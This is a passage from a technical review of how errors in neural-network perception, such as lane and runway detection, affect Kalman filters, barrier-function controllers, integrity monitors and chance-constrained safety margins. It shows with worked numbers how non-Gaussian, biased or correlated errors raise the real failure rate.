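These position covariances were less well calibrated than the pixel covariances, partly because of the straight-line approximation. The formula also treats the aircraft's orientation as exactly known, a weakness the paper does not mention. This assumption is reasonable if an accurate inertial sensor supplies the orientation, but the paper also gives the formula for systems that estimate orientation from the same image. At a distance of 1,000 m, a heading error of 0.1 degrees shifts the estimated position about 1.7 m sideways, and the formula leaves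 this out.

### What a Kalman filter needs

A Kalman filter predicts the car's position from its earlier estimate and a model of its motion, then corrects the prediction with the new camera measurement. Let P be the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The filter moves its estimate a fraction K, the gain, of the way from the prediction to the measurement. If the two errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the corrected estimate has an error variance of

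(1 − K)²·P + K²·R.

This is the rule for the variance of a sum, so it holds for any error distribution. The filter uses the gain that minimizes this variance, K = P/(P + R). A correct covariance therefore requires zero-mean, uncorrelated errors, correct values of P and R, and a linear model, but not Gaussian errors. If the errors are not Gaussian, the filter is still the most accurate linear method, though a nonlinear one may be more accurate.

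The filter uses the network's predicted variance as R, so an error in it affects both the estimate and its reported uncertainty. Suppose P and R are both 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 0.10 m each. The gain is then 0.5, and the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.071 m. If the camera's real standard deviation is 0.20 m, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.112 m. A margin of 3.09 reported standard deviations then fails about once in 40 cases, even if every error is Gaussian. For this reason, Klushyn and colleagues call calibrated covariances a functional requirement of their landing system. They also show an approach to Charlotte airport in fog, where the network failed in several images and its predicted covariances did not consistently reflect the failure. A filter would give far too much weight to the measurements whose covariances missed it.

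The filter's tail probabilities are correct only if the errors are Gaussian. Suppose the prediction and the camera each have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, but their estimates of the car's position differ by 0.60 m. The filter puts the car halfway between them and reports a standard deviation of 0.071 m. It would report the same value if the two agreed, because the variance formula does not include the measurement. This is correct for Gaussian errors, but if the camera is occasionally badly wrong, the car is probably close to the predicted position, which is more than four reported standard deviations from the filter's estimate.

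Filtering can also make heavy tails lighter, because it averages many errors. If camera errors are independent and the gain stays at 0.1, their combined contribution has about a tenth of the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) of a single camera error. The benefit shrinks when errors persist from image to image. Klushyn and colleagues calculate each position from a single image, without smoothing or tracking, because their filter assumes uncorrelated measurements. This avoids adding correlation, but similar images can still produce similar errors.

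### Barrier functions for uncertain positions

A control barrier function, h, is a function of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive wherever the vehicle is safe. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −h.

If h is the distance in metres to the lane edge, a car 0.5 m from the edge may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s, and a car at the edge may not move outward. A car that starts in the lane therefore stays there, as long as the controller knows the car's position and always has a command that satisfies the condition.

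Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, apply this condition to the mean and covariance from a Kalman filter instead of the unknown true state. They call this pair the belief. For a car with an estimated offset ŷ and a limit b, the function becomes

h = b − ŷ − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)·σ.

The last term is the Gaussian margin for a chance constraint. (The paper's worked example, a drone near a wall, prints this term with a plus sign, which would let the drone's estimated position go past the wall. The general formula has the correct sign.)

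Unlike a controller with a fixed margin, this one accounts for changes in σ. If the camera stops working for a moment and σ grows from 0.10 m to 0.12 m, the 1-in-1,000 margin grows from 0.31 m to 0.37 m. A car close to the limit then has to steer away from it, even though its estimated position hasn't changed. Vahs and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor exposed to wind and varying sensor quality. They report that it was safer than barrier functions that use only the estimated state, and that the controller ran at up to 1,000 updates a second.

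The Gaussian assumption also matters when a measurement arrives, because the estimate then jumps. Suppose the car is at the edge of its margin with σ = 0.12 m, and the next measurement reduces σ to 0.10 m. The margin shrinks by 6 cm, while the estimate moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(0.12² − 0.10²) = 0.066 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate has an 18% chance of moving more than 6 cm towards the limit, which would leave the car closer to the limit than its margin allows. Vahs and colleagues derive a bound on this probability and the extra buffer needed to reduce it. In this example, reducing the probability to 1% requires an extra buffer of 9 cm.

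They acknowledge that the filter's Gaussian belief is exact only for linear systems and leave the mismatch between the modelled and true beliefs to future work. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) extends risk-aware control to non-Gaussian beliefs.

Walia and colleagues replace the quantile in the barrier function with the average over the worst fraction δ of outcomes. For Gaussian errors, the multiplier of σ becomes

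φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)) / δ,

where φ is the standard normal density. At δ = 1% it is 2.67, compared with 2.33 for the quantile. If σ is 0.10 m and the limit is 0.25 m away, the car satisfies the chance constraint, which needs 0.23 m, but not the tail-average condition, which needs 0.27 m. The reverse cannot happen. The quantile is the mildest of the worst 1% of outcomes, so if their average is safe, the quantile is too. Walia and colleagues cite Vahs and colleagues for their claim that the two conditions are equivalent, but Vahs and colleagues state this for the quantile.

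A tail average depends on how large the worst errors are, but the multiplier of 2.67 assumes that those errors are Gaussian, so it does not account for heavy tails. The condition is the same as an ordinary Gaussian chance constraint with a permitted risk of 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 100.

Walia and colleagues' main change is to the filter. They model a sensor reading as (1 + p) times the true value plus ordinary noise, where p is random with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p. For a position, their filter expects a reading of (1 + μ_p)·ŷ plus any constant bias, and adds

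σ_p²·(P + ŷ²)

to the measurement variance. The filter therefore corrects for the bias and gives less weight to measurements far from the origin, where the noise is larger.

In the one-dimensional simulation, the vehicle heads for position 6 but must not pass position 5, and it receives a measurement only once every 10 seconds. With the new filter, it reached 4.96. With the standard filter, its estimated position crossed the limit, reaching 5.004, while its true position never exceeded 4.64. The standard filter was also badly overconfident in the two-dimensional test. Its typical tracking error was 3.57, about ten times the new filter's 0.34, but it reported less than half the average total variance.

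These results are good evidence for modelling a known bias, but they provide little evidence about the shape of the error distribution, because Walia and colleagues simulated Gaussian noise. Their filter also used the same noise model that generated the measurements, whereas a designer with a real camera would have to estimate the bias and the scatter, and check that both grow in proportion to position.

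Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, learn the bias from data. They record true states alongside the network's estimates and fit the errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for each input. The mean corrects the estimate, and the variance sets the size of an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. They then train a controller and a barrier function together to tolerate this uncertainty. If the ellipsoids are too large for any safe controller, the method collects more data, and may finally list the estimates that are too ambiguous. They tested it on camera-based lane keeping in a driving simulator, among other tasks. Because the method corrects the bias, the errors need not have zero mean, but the ellipsoid's stated probability of containing the true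 state still relies on the noise being Gaussian.

### Checking measurements against each other

A monitor can use the same variances to detect large errors while the system is running. The runway monitor of Valentin and colleagues fits an aircraft position and orientation to the four predicted corners, then sums the squared misfits, each divided by its predicted variance. If the variances are correct and the corner errors are uncorrelated, this sum averages 2, whatever the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are also Gaussian, the sum has the chi-squared distribution described earlier, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold t is exp(−t/2). Allowing one false alarm per 100,000 images then gives t = 23.0.

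The false alarm rate is very sensitive to the predicted variances. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their own network's predicted standard deviations by 20%. If the real standard deviations are that much larger than predicted, the statistic is 1.44 times as large, and the false alarm rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. At 30 images a second, the slowest speed they report, independent errors would then cause a false alarm every 99 seconds instead of every 56 minutes.

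When predicted variances are too large, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues explain this correctly but then reverse it, recommending slightly large variances because these supposedly keep the monitor sensitive and cause more false alarms. Their printed algorithm also needs correcting, because it rejects an image when the chi-squared density exceeds a threshold. That density is highest for the smallest misfits, so the algorithm would reject the most consistent images. Using the cumulative probability instead gives the intended behaviour.

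To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues recalculated the statistic for every validation image as if the network had misplaced the runway's corner points by 184 m. These values were clearly separated from those of the normal predictions. The test shows that the monitor can detect one large, geometrically inconsistent fault, but it does not measure how often the monitor would miss smaller ones.

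### Protection levels

A fault that passes the consistency test can still give the aircraft a wrong position. Satellite navigation systems therefore compute a protection level, a bound on the current position error that allows for undetected faults. If this bound exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew uses other instruments. The integrity risk is the permitted probability of a dangerous error without an alarm.

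Beyer Bruvik and colleagues derive a protection level for runway images. For each direction of position or orientation it is

protection level = g·λ + k·σ,

where g·λ bounds the effect of the worst undetected fault and k·σ covers ordinary Gaussian noise.

The integrity risk is split equally between images with and without a fault. In an example with a total risk of 1 in 100,000, this leaves 1 in 200,000 for ordinary noise in fault-free images. A Gaussian error exceeds k = 4.56 standard deviations, in either direction, with that probability.

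The other half of the risk, 1 in 200,000, is for faults. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner prediction is faulty once in 10,000 images, independently of the others, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. The monitor may therefore miss at most 1 fault in 80. It raises an alarm when the misfit exceeds √23.0 = 4.8 standardised units, which gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary noise can partly cancel the misfit caused by a fault, so a fault can go undetected even if its own misfit is above the threshold. A fault that causes a misfit of about 7.0 units goes undetected once in 80 times, which gives λ = 7.0.

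The factor g converts this misfit into a position error. Part of any fault looks exactly like a movement of the aircraft, so the fit absorbs it into the estimated position, and the rest remains as misfit. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate the ratio of position error to misfit for the worst fault direction in each corner, and g is the largest of the four ratios. The value of g depends on the geometry and the predicted variances, but not on the shape of the error distribution. If every predicted standard deviation doubles, g doubles too. The values of k, λ and the threshold are all calculated assuming Gaussian noise.

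They calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with pixel noise that had a standard deviation of 1 pixel in each coordinate. The table shows the results 2 km from the runway.

| Direction | Orientation estimated from the image | Orientation supplied by another sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | More than 700 m | Less than 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m and 6 m |

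When the orientation is estimated from the image, even the smallest of these bounds is about half the runway's width. The bound along the runway is so large because moving forward and tilting the nose shift the corners in almost the same way. Taking the orientation from an external source removes this ambiguity, although the calculation treats that orientation as exact.

More reference points also tighten the bound. At 1 km from the runway, the bound along the runway fell from over 400 m with four corners to about 32 m with 20 points along the runway edges, and to below 26 m with 30. When the number of points n is large, the noise term falls in proportion to 1/√n and the fault term falls faster, roughly as n^(−3/4). Both results assume that errors at different points are independent.

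Counting large errors as faults makes the Gaussian assumption much easier to defend. A designer whose network has heavy-tailed errors could class every error above, say, four predicted standard deviations as a fault, so that the heavy tail raises the fault probability instead of invalidating k. But the designer has to know that probability. Satellite operators have long records of faults, whereas Beyer Bruvik and colleagues had none for runway networks and assumed the figure of 1 in 10,000. They state that operational use would require a bound on the real fault rate.

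The assumption of independent faults is even more doubtful. With four corners and an estimated orientation, the method can allow for a fault in only one corner at a time. If each corner fails independently with probability p, two fail together with probability of about 6p². This is negligible at p = 1 in 10,000, but at 1.3 in 1,000 it equals the whole integrity risk of 1 in 100,000, and no finite protection level exists. The common failure that Valentin and colleagues describe, a misplaced far end of the runway, affects two corners at once. If it occurred once in 10,000 images, its probability would be ten times the integrity risk. The monitor might detect most of these faults, but the protection level would not cover the ones it missed. An external orientation would help here too, because the method could then monitor faults in two corners at once.

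The risk figures in this example are illustrative, not certification requirements. Standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Federal Aviation Administration already require protection levels for satellite navigation. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. On that principle, a designer should take the integrity risk and alert limits from the requirements for the planned operation, then work out what error model the network has to satisfy.

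### Spreading the permitted risk over time

The chance constraint that Vahs and colleagues enforce holds at each instant, but a designer usually needs a limit on the risk for a whole trip. The simplest way to get one is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the risk over N images below Δ, the designer permits a risk of

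δ = Δ/N

for each image. The table applies this to a camera that takes 40 images a second, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.10 m and a total permitted risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Period covered | Permitted risk per image | Gaussian quantile | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.31 m |
| 1 minute | 1 in 2.4 million | 4.93 | 0.49 m |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 24 million | 5.36 | 0.54 m |
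| 1 hour | 1 in 144 million | 5.67 | 0.57 m |
| 10 hours | 1 in 1.44 billion | 6.06 | 0.61 m |

Under the Gaussian model, a margin that covers ten hours is only 30 cm larger than one that covers a single image. But the designer then relies on the errors being Gaussian at probabilities so small that they are almost impossible to test. Confirming the 10-minute margin directly would take at least 72 million independent error samples, none of them exceeding the margin.

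The union bound holds however the errors depend on one another, and it is almost exact when they are independent. If the same error lasts for the whole trip, the car faces only one random error, and a margin of 0.31 m would have been enough. The bound covers only the moments when images arrive, so the margin must also allow for movement between them.

The same rule applies to several limits at once. Walia and colleagues' two-dimensional vehicle has an upper and a lower limit, each with a permitted risk of 1 in 1,000, so the bound on its total risk at any moment is 2 in 1,000. A designer who wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 overall can permit a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each limit.

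The designer does not have to give every image an equal share of the risk. Suppose only 1,200 of the 24,000 images in a 10-minute trip come from a narrow stretch of road. If the designer assigns half the total risk to those images, the margin there falls from 0.54 m to 0.49 m. On the rest of the road, where there is more room, it rises to 0.55 m.

Dividing the integrity risk among images also reduces a protection level's allowance for faults. An aircraft flying the last 6 km at 70 m/s takes about 86 seconds, and a camera running at 30 images a second records about 2,600 images in that time. If the integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 applies to the whole approach, each image's share is about 1 in 260 million. At Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' assumed fault rate, two corners fail together in about 1 image in 17 million, which is 16 times that share. With four corners and an estimated orientation,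 no finite protection level would then meet the requirement. This result is too pessimistic if a typical fault lasts for many images, because the union bound counts it again in each one. A less pessimistic calculation would require the designer to measure how long faults last as well as how often they begin.

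## How much risk a wrong error distribution adds

The safety margin Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)·σ fails with probability δ only if the errors average zero, have the predicted variance on every image and follow a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the probability that the true offset lies beyond the margin, on the side of the lane marking, when one of these assumptions is wrong and the designer does not know it. The margins are those of the camera-guided vehicle with a predicted standard deviation of 0.10 m.

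| Real errors | Margin 0.23 m | Margin 0.31 m | Margin 0.43 m | Margin 0.52 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as assumed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom, predicted variance | 1 in 67 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 20% larger than predicted | 1 in 38 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Gaussian, bias of 0.05 m towards the marking | 1 in 29 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 770,000 |
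| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 m on half the images and 0.13 m on the rest | 1 in 51 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Uniform, predicted variance | Never | Never | Never | Never |

In the 0.31 m column, four different mistakes each raise the failure rate to about 1 in 200, so a designer who counts failures at that margin cannot tell which assumption is wrong. In the 0.52 m column, the highest failure rate among the same four mistakes is more than 400 times the lowest.

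Heavy-tailed errors add by far the most risk when the target risk is small. If the car's perception produces one independent error per second, a margin set for a risk of 1 in 10 million should fail about once every 2,800 hours of driving. With Student-t errors, the same margin fails about once every 30 minutes.

An ordinary coverage check would miss this. The central 95% interval of the Gaussian model contains 94.7% of the Student-t errors, and distinguishing that from 95% would take roughly 30,000 independent errors. Five degrees of freedom is not extreme. Pernot fitted the tails of the standardised errors in the nine chemistry and materials datasets and found degrees of freedom from 0.9 to 20, with five of the nine below 5. Perception errors may have lighter or heavier tails than these.

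Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. If the errors are Student-t, 20% larger than predicted and biased by 0.05 m, the 0.31 m margin fails once in 52 images and the 0.52 m margin once in 510.

### Why small risks suffer most

Far from the centre, the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds k standard deviations is approximately

exp(−k²/2) / (k·√(2π)).

The exponent contains k², so the tail gets steeper the further out the margin lies. A small mistake about where the margin sits on this curve matters more when the curve is steeper. If the errors have a bias of b predicted standard deviations, the real failure probability exceeds the nominal one by a factor of about

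exp(k·b − b²/2) · k/(k − b).

For b = 0.5 this is about 5 at k = 3.09 and 13 at k = 5.20. If the true standard deviation is s times the predicted one, the factor is about

s · exp(½·k²·(1 − 1/s²)).

For s = 1.2, the factor is about 5 at k = 3.09 and 75 at k = 5.20. It grows faster with k than the factor for a bias does because its exponent contains k² instead of k.

A Student-t tail falls more slowly than this exponential decline. With 5 degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding k standard deviations eventually falls only as 1/k⁵. Widening the 0.52 m margin by another 0.10 m cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 3.5 billion under the Gaussian model, but only from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 4,100 with Student-t errors. A designer who responds to doubts about the error model by setting a smaller nominal risk therefore gets much less protection than calculated under the Gaussian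 model.

### When the Gaussian margin is larger than necessary

A Gaussian margin can be larger than necessary even when the errors have heavy tails. As with the human joints, a Gaussian with the right variance is too wide for the ordinary errors, so fewer errors than it predicts fall beyond a margin at moderate distances. For a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the Gaussian margin becomes too small beyond about 1.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to a nominal risk of about 3%. With these errors, a Gaussian margin set for a risk of 1 in 20 fails once in 23 images.

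In *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015) describe the same pattern for forecast errors in power grids. They find that a Student-t margin is larger than a Gaussian one when the permitted risk is below about 3%, and smaller when the permitted risk is above that level.

The Gaussian margin is also too large when errors are bounded. Uniform errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m never exceed 0.17 m, so a designer who sets aside 0.52 m wastes 0.35 m of the 1.10 m available on each side of the car. *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Gaussian Noise Distributions* (2019), a paper on robot motion planning, reports that upper bounds on collision probability based on Gaussian errors are rather conservative, and that planners using them do poorly in narrow passages.

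A hard limit is realistic for some uncertainties, such as how far a car will travel in the next second. Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, point out that a Gaussian gives some probability to places that another vehicle could not physically reach. This argument applies poorly to a network's own errors, because physics does not stop a network from mistaking a tar seam for a lane marking.

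### The worst case for a given variance

A designer who trusts the predicted mean and variance but not the shape can ask how badly any distribution with that mean and variance could behave. Cantelli's inequality gives the answer. Let z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let v be positive. Whenever z ≥ v, the ratio (1 + vz)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, so its square is too. The square is never negative, so the probability of z ≥ v cannot exceed the average of that square:

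Pr(z ≥ v) ≤ (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a multiplier of √((1 − δ)/δ), which replaces the Gaussian quantile. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 31.6 instead of 3.09.

Stronger assumptions give smaller multipliers. If the distribution is unimodal (has a single peak), the bound falls to 4/9 of Cantelli's, and the multiplier becomes √(4/(9δ) − 1). If it is also symmetric, the multiplier is √(2/(9δ)). Both formulas apply to risks below 1 in 6. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves such bounds for several classes of distribution and constructs the distributions that reach them, so no smaller multiplier is possible without further assumptions.

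| Permitted risk | Gaussian | Symmetric and unimodal | Unimodal | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.71 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 14.9 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 149 | 211 | 316 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 1,490 | 2,110 | 3,160 |

For the camera-guided vehicle, the three worst-case margins at 1 in 1,000 are 1.49 m, 2.11 m and 3.16 m, all larger than the 1.10 m between the centred car and the lane marking. At 1 in 10 million, the margin for an arbitrary distribution is 316 m. For that margin to fit within 1.10 m, the standard deviation of the network's error would have to be about a third of a millimetre.

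The margins grow so quickly because the worst-case distributions are strange. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, Cantelli's bound is exact for a network that is wrong by 3.16 m on one image in 1,000 and by 3 mm in the other direction on all the others. The rare error accounts for almost all the variance. The worst unimodal distribution is hardly more plausible. It has an identical error of 5 mm on 997 images in 1,000, and errors spread evenly out to 3.16 m on the other three. A histogram of a few hundred errors would rule out both distributions, but the bounds use only the mean and variance.

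These bounds are more useful when the permitted risk is larger. *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (2020) compares robot paths planned at a 5% risk with a Gaussian margin and with a margin that holds for any distribution. The paper warns that the Gaussian version can significantly underestimate the real risk. If the mean and variance are right, the real risk with the Gaussian margin is at most 12% for unimodal errors and 27% for any errors. For the Student-t above, it is slightly below 5%. The warning is therefore justified mainly when the mean or variance may be wrong. The more cautious planner also rejected paths through relatively narrow gaps near the goal.

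Wang and colleagues call Cantelli's inequality excessively conservative for many applications and recommend using the tightest bound whose assumptions hold. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023) takes this approach to collision avoidance between vehicles, using the unimodal bound. A perception network that sometimes confuses two edges has an error distribution with two peaks, so the unimodal bound does not apply.

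For such cases, Wang and colleagues apply Cantelli's inequality to each component of a mixture separately and average the resulting bounds. The two networks that disagree about a worn lane marking place the car 0.40 m to the left and 0.40 m to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Applied to the overall mean and variance, the inequality limits the probability that the car is more than 1 m to the right to 15%. Applying it to each network's prediction and averaging the two bounds lowers that limit to 1.6%.

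All of these bounds still need the correct mean and variance, although they tolerate small errors. If the real standard deviation is 20% larger than predicted, a margin set with Cantelli's inequality for a 1-in-1,000 failure rate can fail at most once in about 700 images. It is more common to assume that the filter's covariance is exactly right. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), for example, computes which positions a vehicle can safely occupy given an uncertain estimate, and the guarantee for the true position holds only if the covariance is exact.

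### Guarantees for every distribution near the assumed one

Between trusting the Gaussian and allowing any shape, a designer can require safety for all distributions that are close to an assumed or measured one. Control engineers call this set of distributions the ambiguity set, and the approach distributionally robust control. The chance constraint becomes

Pr(y > b) ≤ δ for every distribution in the ambiguity set.

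If the set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, the result is Cantelli's margin. Many recent methods instead define closeness by the Wasserstein distance. Picture one distribution as a heap of sand that someone has to reshape into the other. The distance is the average distance the sand moves under the most economical plan. As *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) defines it, for two distributions μ and ν and a power r of at least 1,

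W_r(μ, ν) = (smallest possible average of |w − w′|^r)^(1/r),

where w follows μ, w′ follows ν, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The ambiguity set is the ball of distributions within a radius θ of the nominal one.

For the simplest case, r = 1, a designer can work out the worst distribution by hand. With the camera-guided vehicle's Gaussian errors and a radius of 1 mm, the most harmful change is to move errors from just below the 0.31 m margin to just above it. About 1.6% of the errors lie above 0.21 m, and moving those that are short of the margin up to it shifts the errors by exactly 1 mm on average over the whole distribution, which is the most the radius allows. The failure rate therefore rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 61 in the worst case.

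To bring the worst case back to δ, the margin has to be approximately

(average of the worst fraction δ of errors) + θ/δ.

With a radius of 1 mm, this gives 0.37 m at a risk of 1 in 100, 1.34 m at 1 in 1,000, and 10 km at 1 in 10 million. Dividing by δ produces such large values because a tiny average movement can move a tiny fraction of the errors very far. With r = 2, which penalises long movements more, the second term is at most θ/√δ, which is 3 cm at 1 in 1,000 and 3.2 m at 1 in 10 million.

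The result depends almost entirely on the radius. With r = 1, a ball around the Gaussian needs a radius of about 1 cm to include the Student-t errors in the first table. The margin for a risk of 1 in 1,000 would then be more than 10 m, because the ball also includes distributions that are far more harmful than the Student-t.

Most methods use data to choose the radius, centring the ball on the distribution of N measured errors and making it large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the average distance between the measured and true distributions is about 0.13/√N metres when r = 1. Reducing this average to 1 mm takes about 17,000 independent errors, and a 1 mm radius with high confidence requires more.

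This choice brings back assumptions the method was meant to avoid. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) sets the radius with results for sub-Gaussian variables, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) also requires a regularity condition on the noise. Without any limit on the tails, no finite sample can rule out a rare and enormous error. The measured errors must also be independent, which is doubtful for successive video frames, and must come from the same conditions as the errors in operation, which is doubtful in a new type of weather.

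Some methods depend less on samples. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L₁ Adaptive Control* (2026) divides the radius into two parts. An adaptive controller guarantees a limit on the part caused by errors in the vehicle model, without any samples, but the part for the environment still comes from data. No such controller limits a perception network's errors, so a designer would have to estimate their part from measurements.

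The shape of the ball matters too. The usual ball treats changes in every direction alike. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) instead uses a learned ball that is wider in some directions than in others, because changes in some directions affect the controller much more. This could suit camera-based detectors, whose errors are much larger along the line of sight than across it.

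*Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) applies the idea to control barrier functions. Its controller takes samples of the robot's possible states from the estimator, calculates the barrier condition for each, and requires the condition to hold for all distributions within a chosen radius of those samples. This avoids passing a covariance through nonlinear formulas. But an overconfident estimator produces samples that are too close together, and only a large enough radius can compensate.

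### Promised and observed failure rates

The experiments below compare a permitted risk with the actual failure rate, but none uses errors from a real perception network. They permit risks between 0.1% and 10%, probably in part because smaller ones are hard to measure. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on planning under unknown disturbances, notes that straightforward simulation can need many samples to estimate small collision probabilities accurately.

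When the errors are Gaussian, the margin formula keeps the collision risk at each step within the permitted level. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) simulates a robot driving among four pedestrians whose movements contain Gaussian noise. Each plan covers 20 time steps, and 100,000 simulated futures determine its actual collision probability. The highest per-step risk observed in 100 experiments was 4.55% when the permitted risk was 5%, and 0.25% when the permitted risk was 0.25%. The risk over a whole plan was higher, up to 12.7% in the 5% case.

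With eight pedestrians, the per-step risk reached 8.65% instead of 5%, because the planner applied the full allowance to each pedestrian separately. Dividing the allowance by eight solved the problem for the 0.25% limit, but the robot's average travel time rose from 16.1 to 18.3 seconds.

The power grid study by Roald and colleagues most clearly isolates the effect of the error distribution's shape. They planned power station output with a permitted risk of 10% of exceeding each network limit, then checked the plans against 2,207 real forecast errors from Austria. They calculated the mean and covariance from the same data, so only the assumed shape could be wrong.

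| Assumed distribution | Multiplier at 10% | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | Average below 10%, worst limit just under 11% |
| Student-t | Smaller than Gaussian | Above 15% for some limits |
| Symmetric and unimodal | 1.49 | 7% on average |
| Unimodal | 1.86 | 3% on average |
| Any distribution | 3.00 | 0.25% on average |

A statistical test rejected normality for most of the limits, yet the Gaussian margin came closest to the permitted risk. The heavier-tailed model did worst, as expected from the changeover at 3%. Roald and colleagues recommend the Gaussian where the permitted risk is a guideline and the unimodal bound where it is strict. That advice makes sense at 10%, but it is of little use for a vehicle that must keep its risk to 1 in 100,000, where the Gaussian and Student-t margins reverse order.

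A wrong mean and variance can add serious risk even when the noise has no heavy tails. In the two-dimensional test of Walia and colleagues, 14% of runs with the standard filter failed, although the noise was purely Gaussian and the permitted risk was 1 in 1,000 at each limit. The failures usually followed a large estimation error at the start or the noisiest measurement, and the vehicle never got back to the safe region. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the permitted risk applies to a single moment and the 14% to whole runs.

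Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control*, tested the shape and size of the noise together. They used Cantelli's multiplier to plan a simulated robot's path among obstacles, with a permitted risk of 10% for the whole path. The robot then attempted the path 1,000 times at each of three noise levels, with Gaussian noise and with heavier-tailed Laplace noise of the same covariance.

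| Variance of the noise | Collisions, Gaussian noise | Collisions, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷, as planned | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 495 | 551 |
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Renganathan and colleagues attribute the additional collisions in the middle row to the heavier tails. The difference is larger than chance would explain, but the size of the noise mattered far more. The noise in that row had a standard deviation 100 times the planned value. They had divided the 10% risk over 1,000 time steps, which allows 1 in 10,000 per step and gives a multiplier of at least 100 on the planned standard deviation. Noise that large would use up roughly all of the margin. Every run followed a path planned with the robust margin, so the experiment does not show how a Gaussian margin would have performed.

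*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) tests a planner that uses Wasserstein balls without being given the noise distribution. In simulation, 99% to 100% of runs along its planned paths succeeded. The difficulty was finding a path, because the most general safety check took 110 to 190 seconds per plan on average, and a faster but more conservative check failed in some narrow passages. A version that chose between checks during planning found a path through one of these passages in 97% of attempts.

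## Errors that persist over time or change with conditions

A trained network normally gives the same estimate each time it processes the same image, so it also makes the same error. Successive images from a moving car differ slightly, but at 72 km/h and 40 images a second the car moves only half a metre between them, so whatever misled the network in one image is probably still in view in the next. The error at time t therefore has two parts,

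e(t) = b(s(t)) + n(t),

where s(t) is the scene, b is a fixed function of it, and n(t) is noise that changes with every image. Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give sensor noise as an example of the changing part, and an obstruction that stays in view over several images as an example of the persistent part.

Averaging over images reduces only the part of the error that changes between them. Suppose a lane camera's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the scene accounts for 90% of their variance. If the scene's contribution stays constant over 100 images and the rest varies independently, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.095 m. A filter that treats all the errors as independent computes 0.010 m.

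### How overconfident the filter becomes

Usually the scene changes gradually, so the correlation between two errors falls as the images get further apart. A simple model gives successive errors a correlation of ρ, and errors k images apart a correlation of ρᵏ. The average of n errors, each with variance σ², then has the variance

(σ²/n) · [1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/n)·ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

With independent errors the bracket equals 1. For 100 images and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive images, it equals 17.2, so the true standard deviation is √17.2 ≈ 4.1 times the one the filter calculates. A margin of 3.09 calculated standard deviations is then 0.75 true ones, and the error exceeds it 23% of the time instead of 0.1%.

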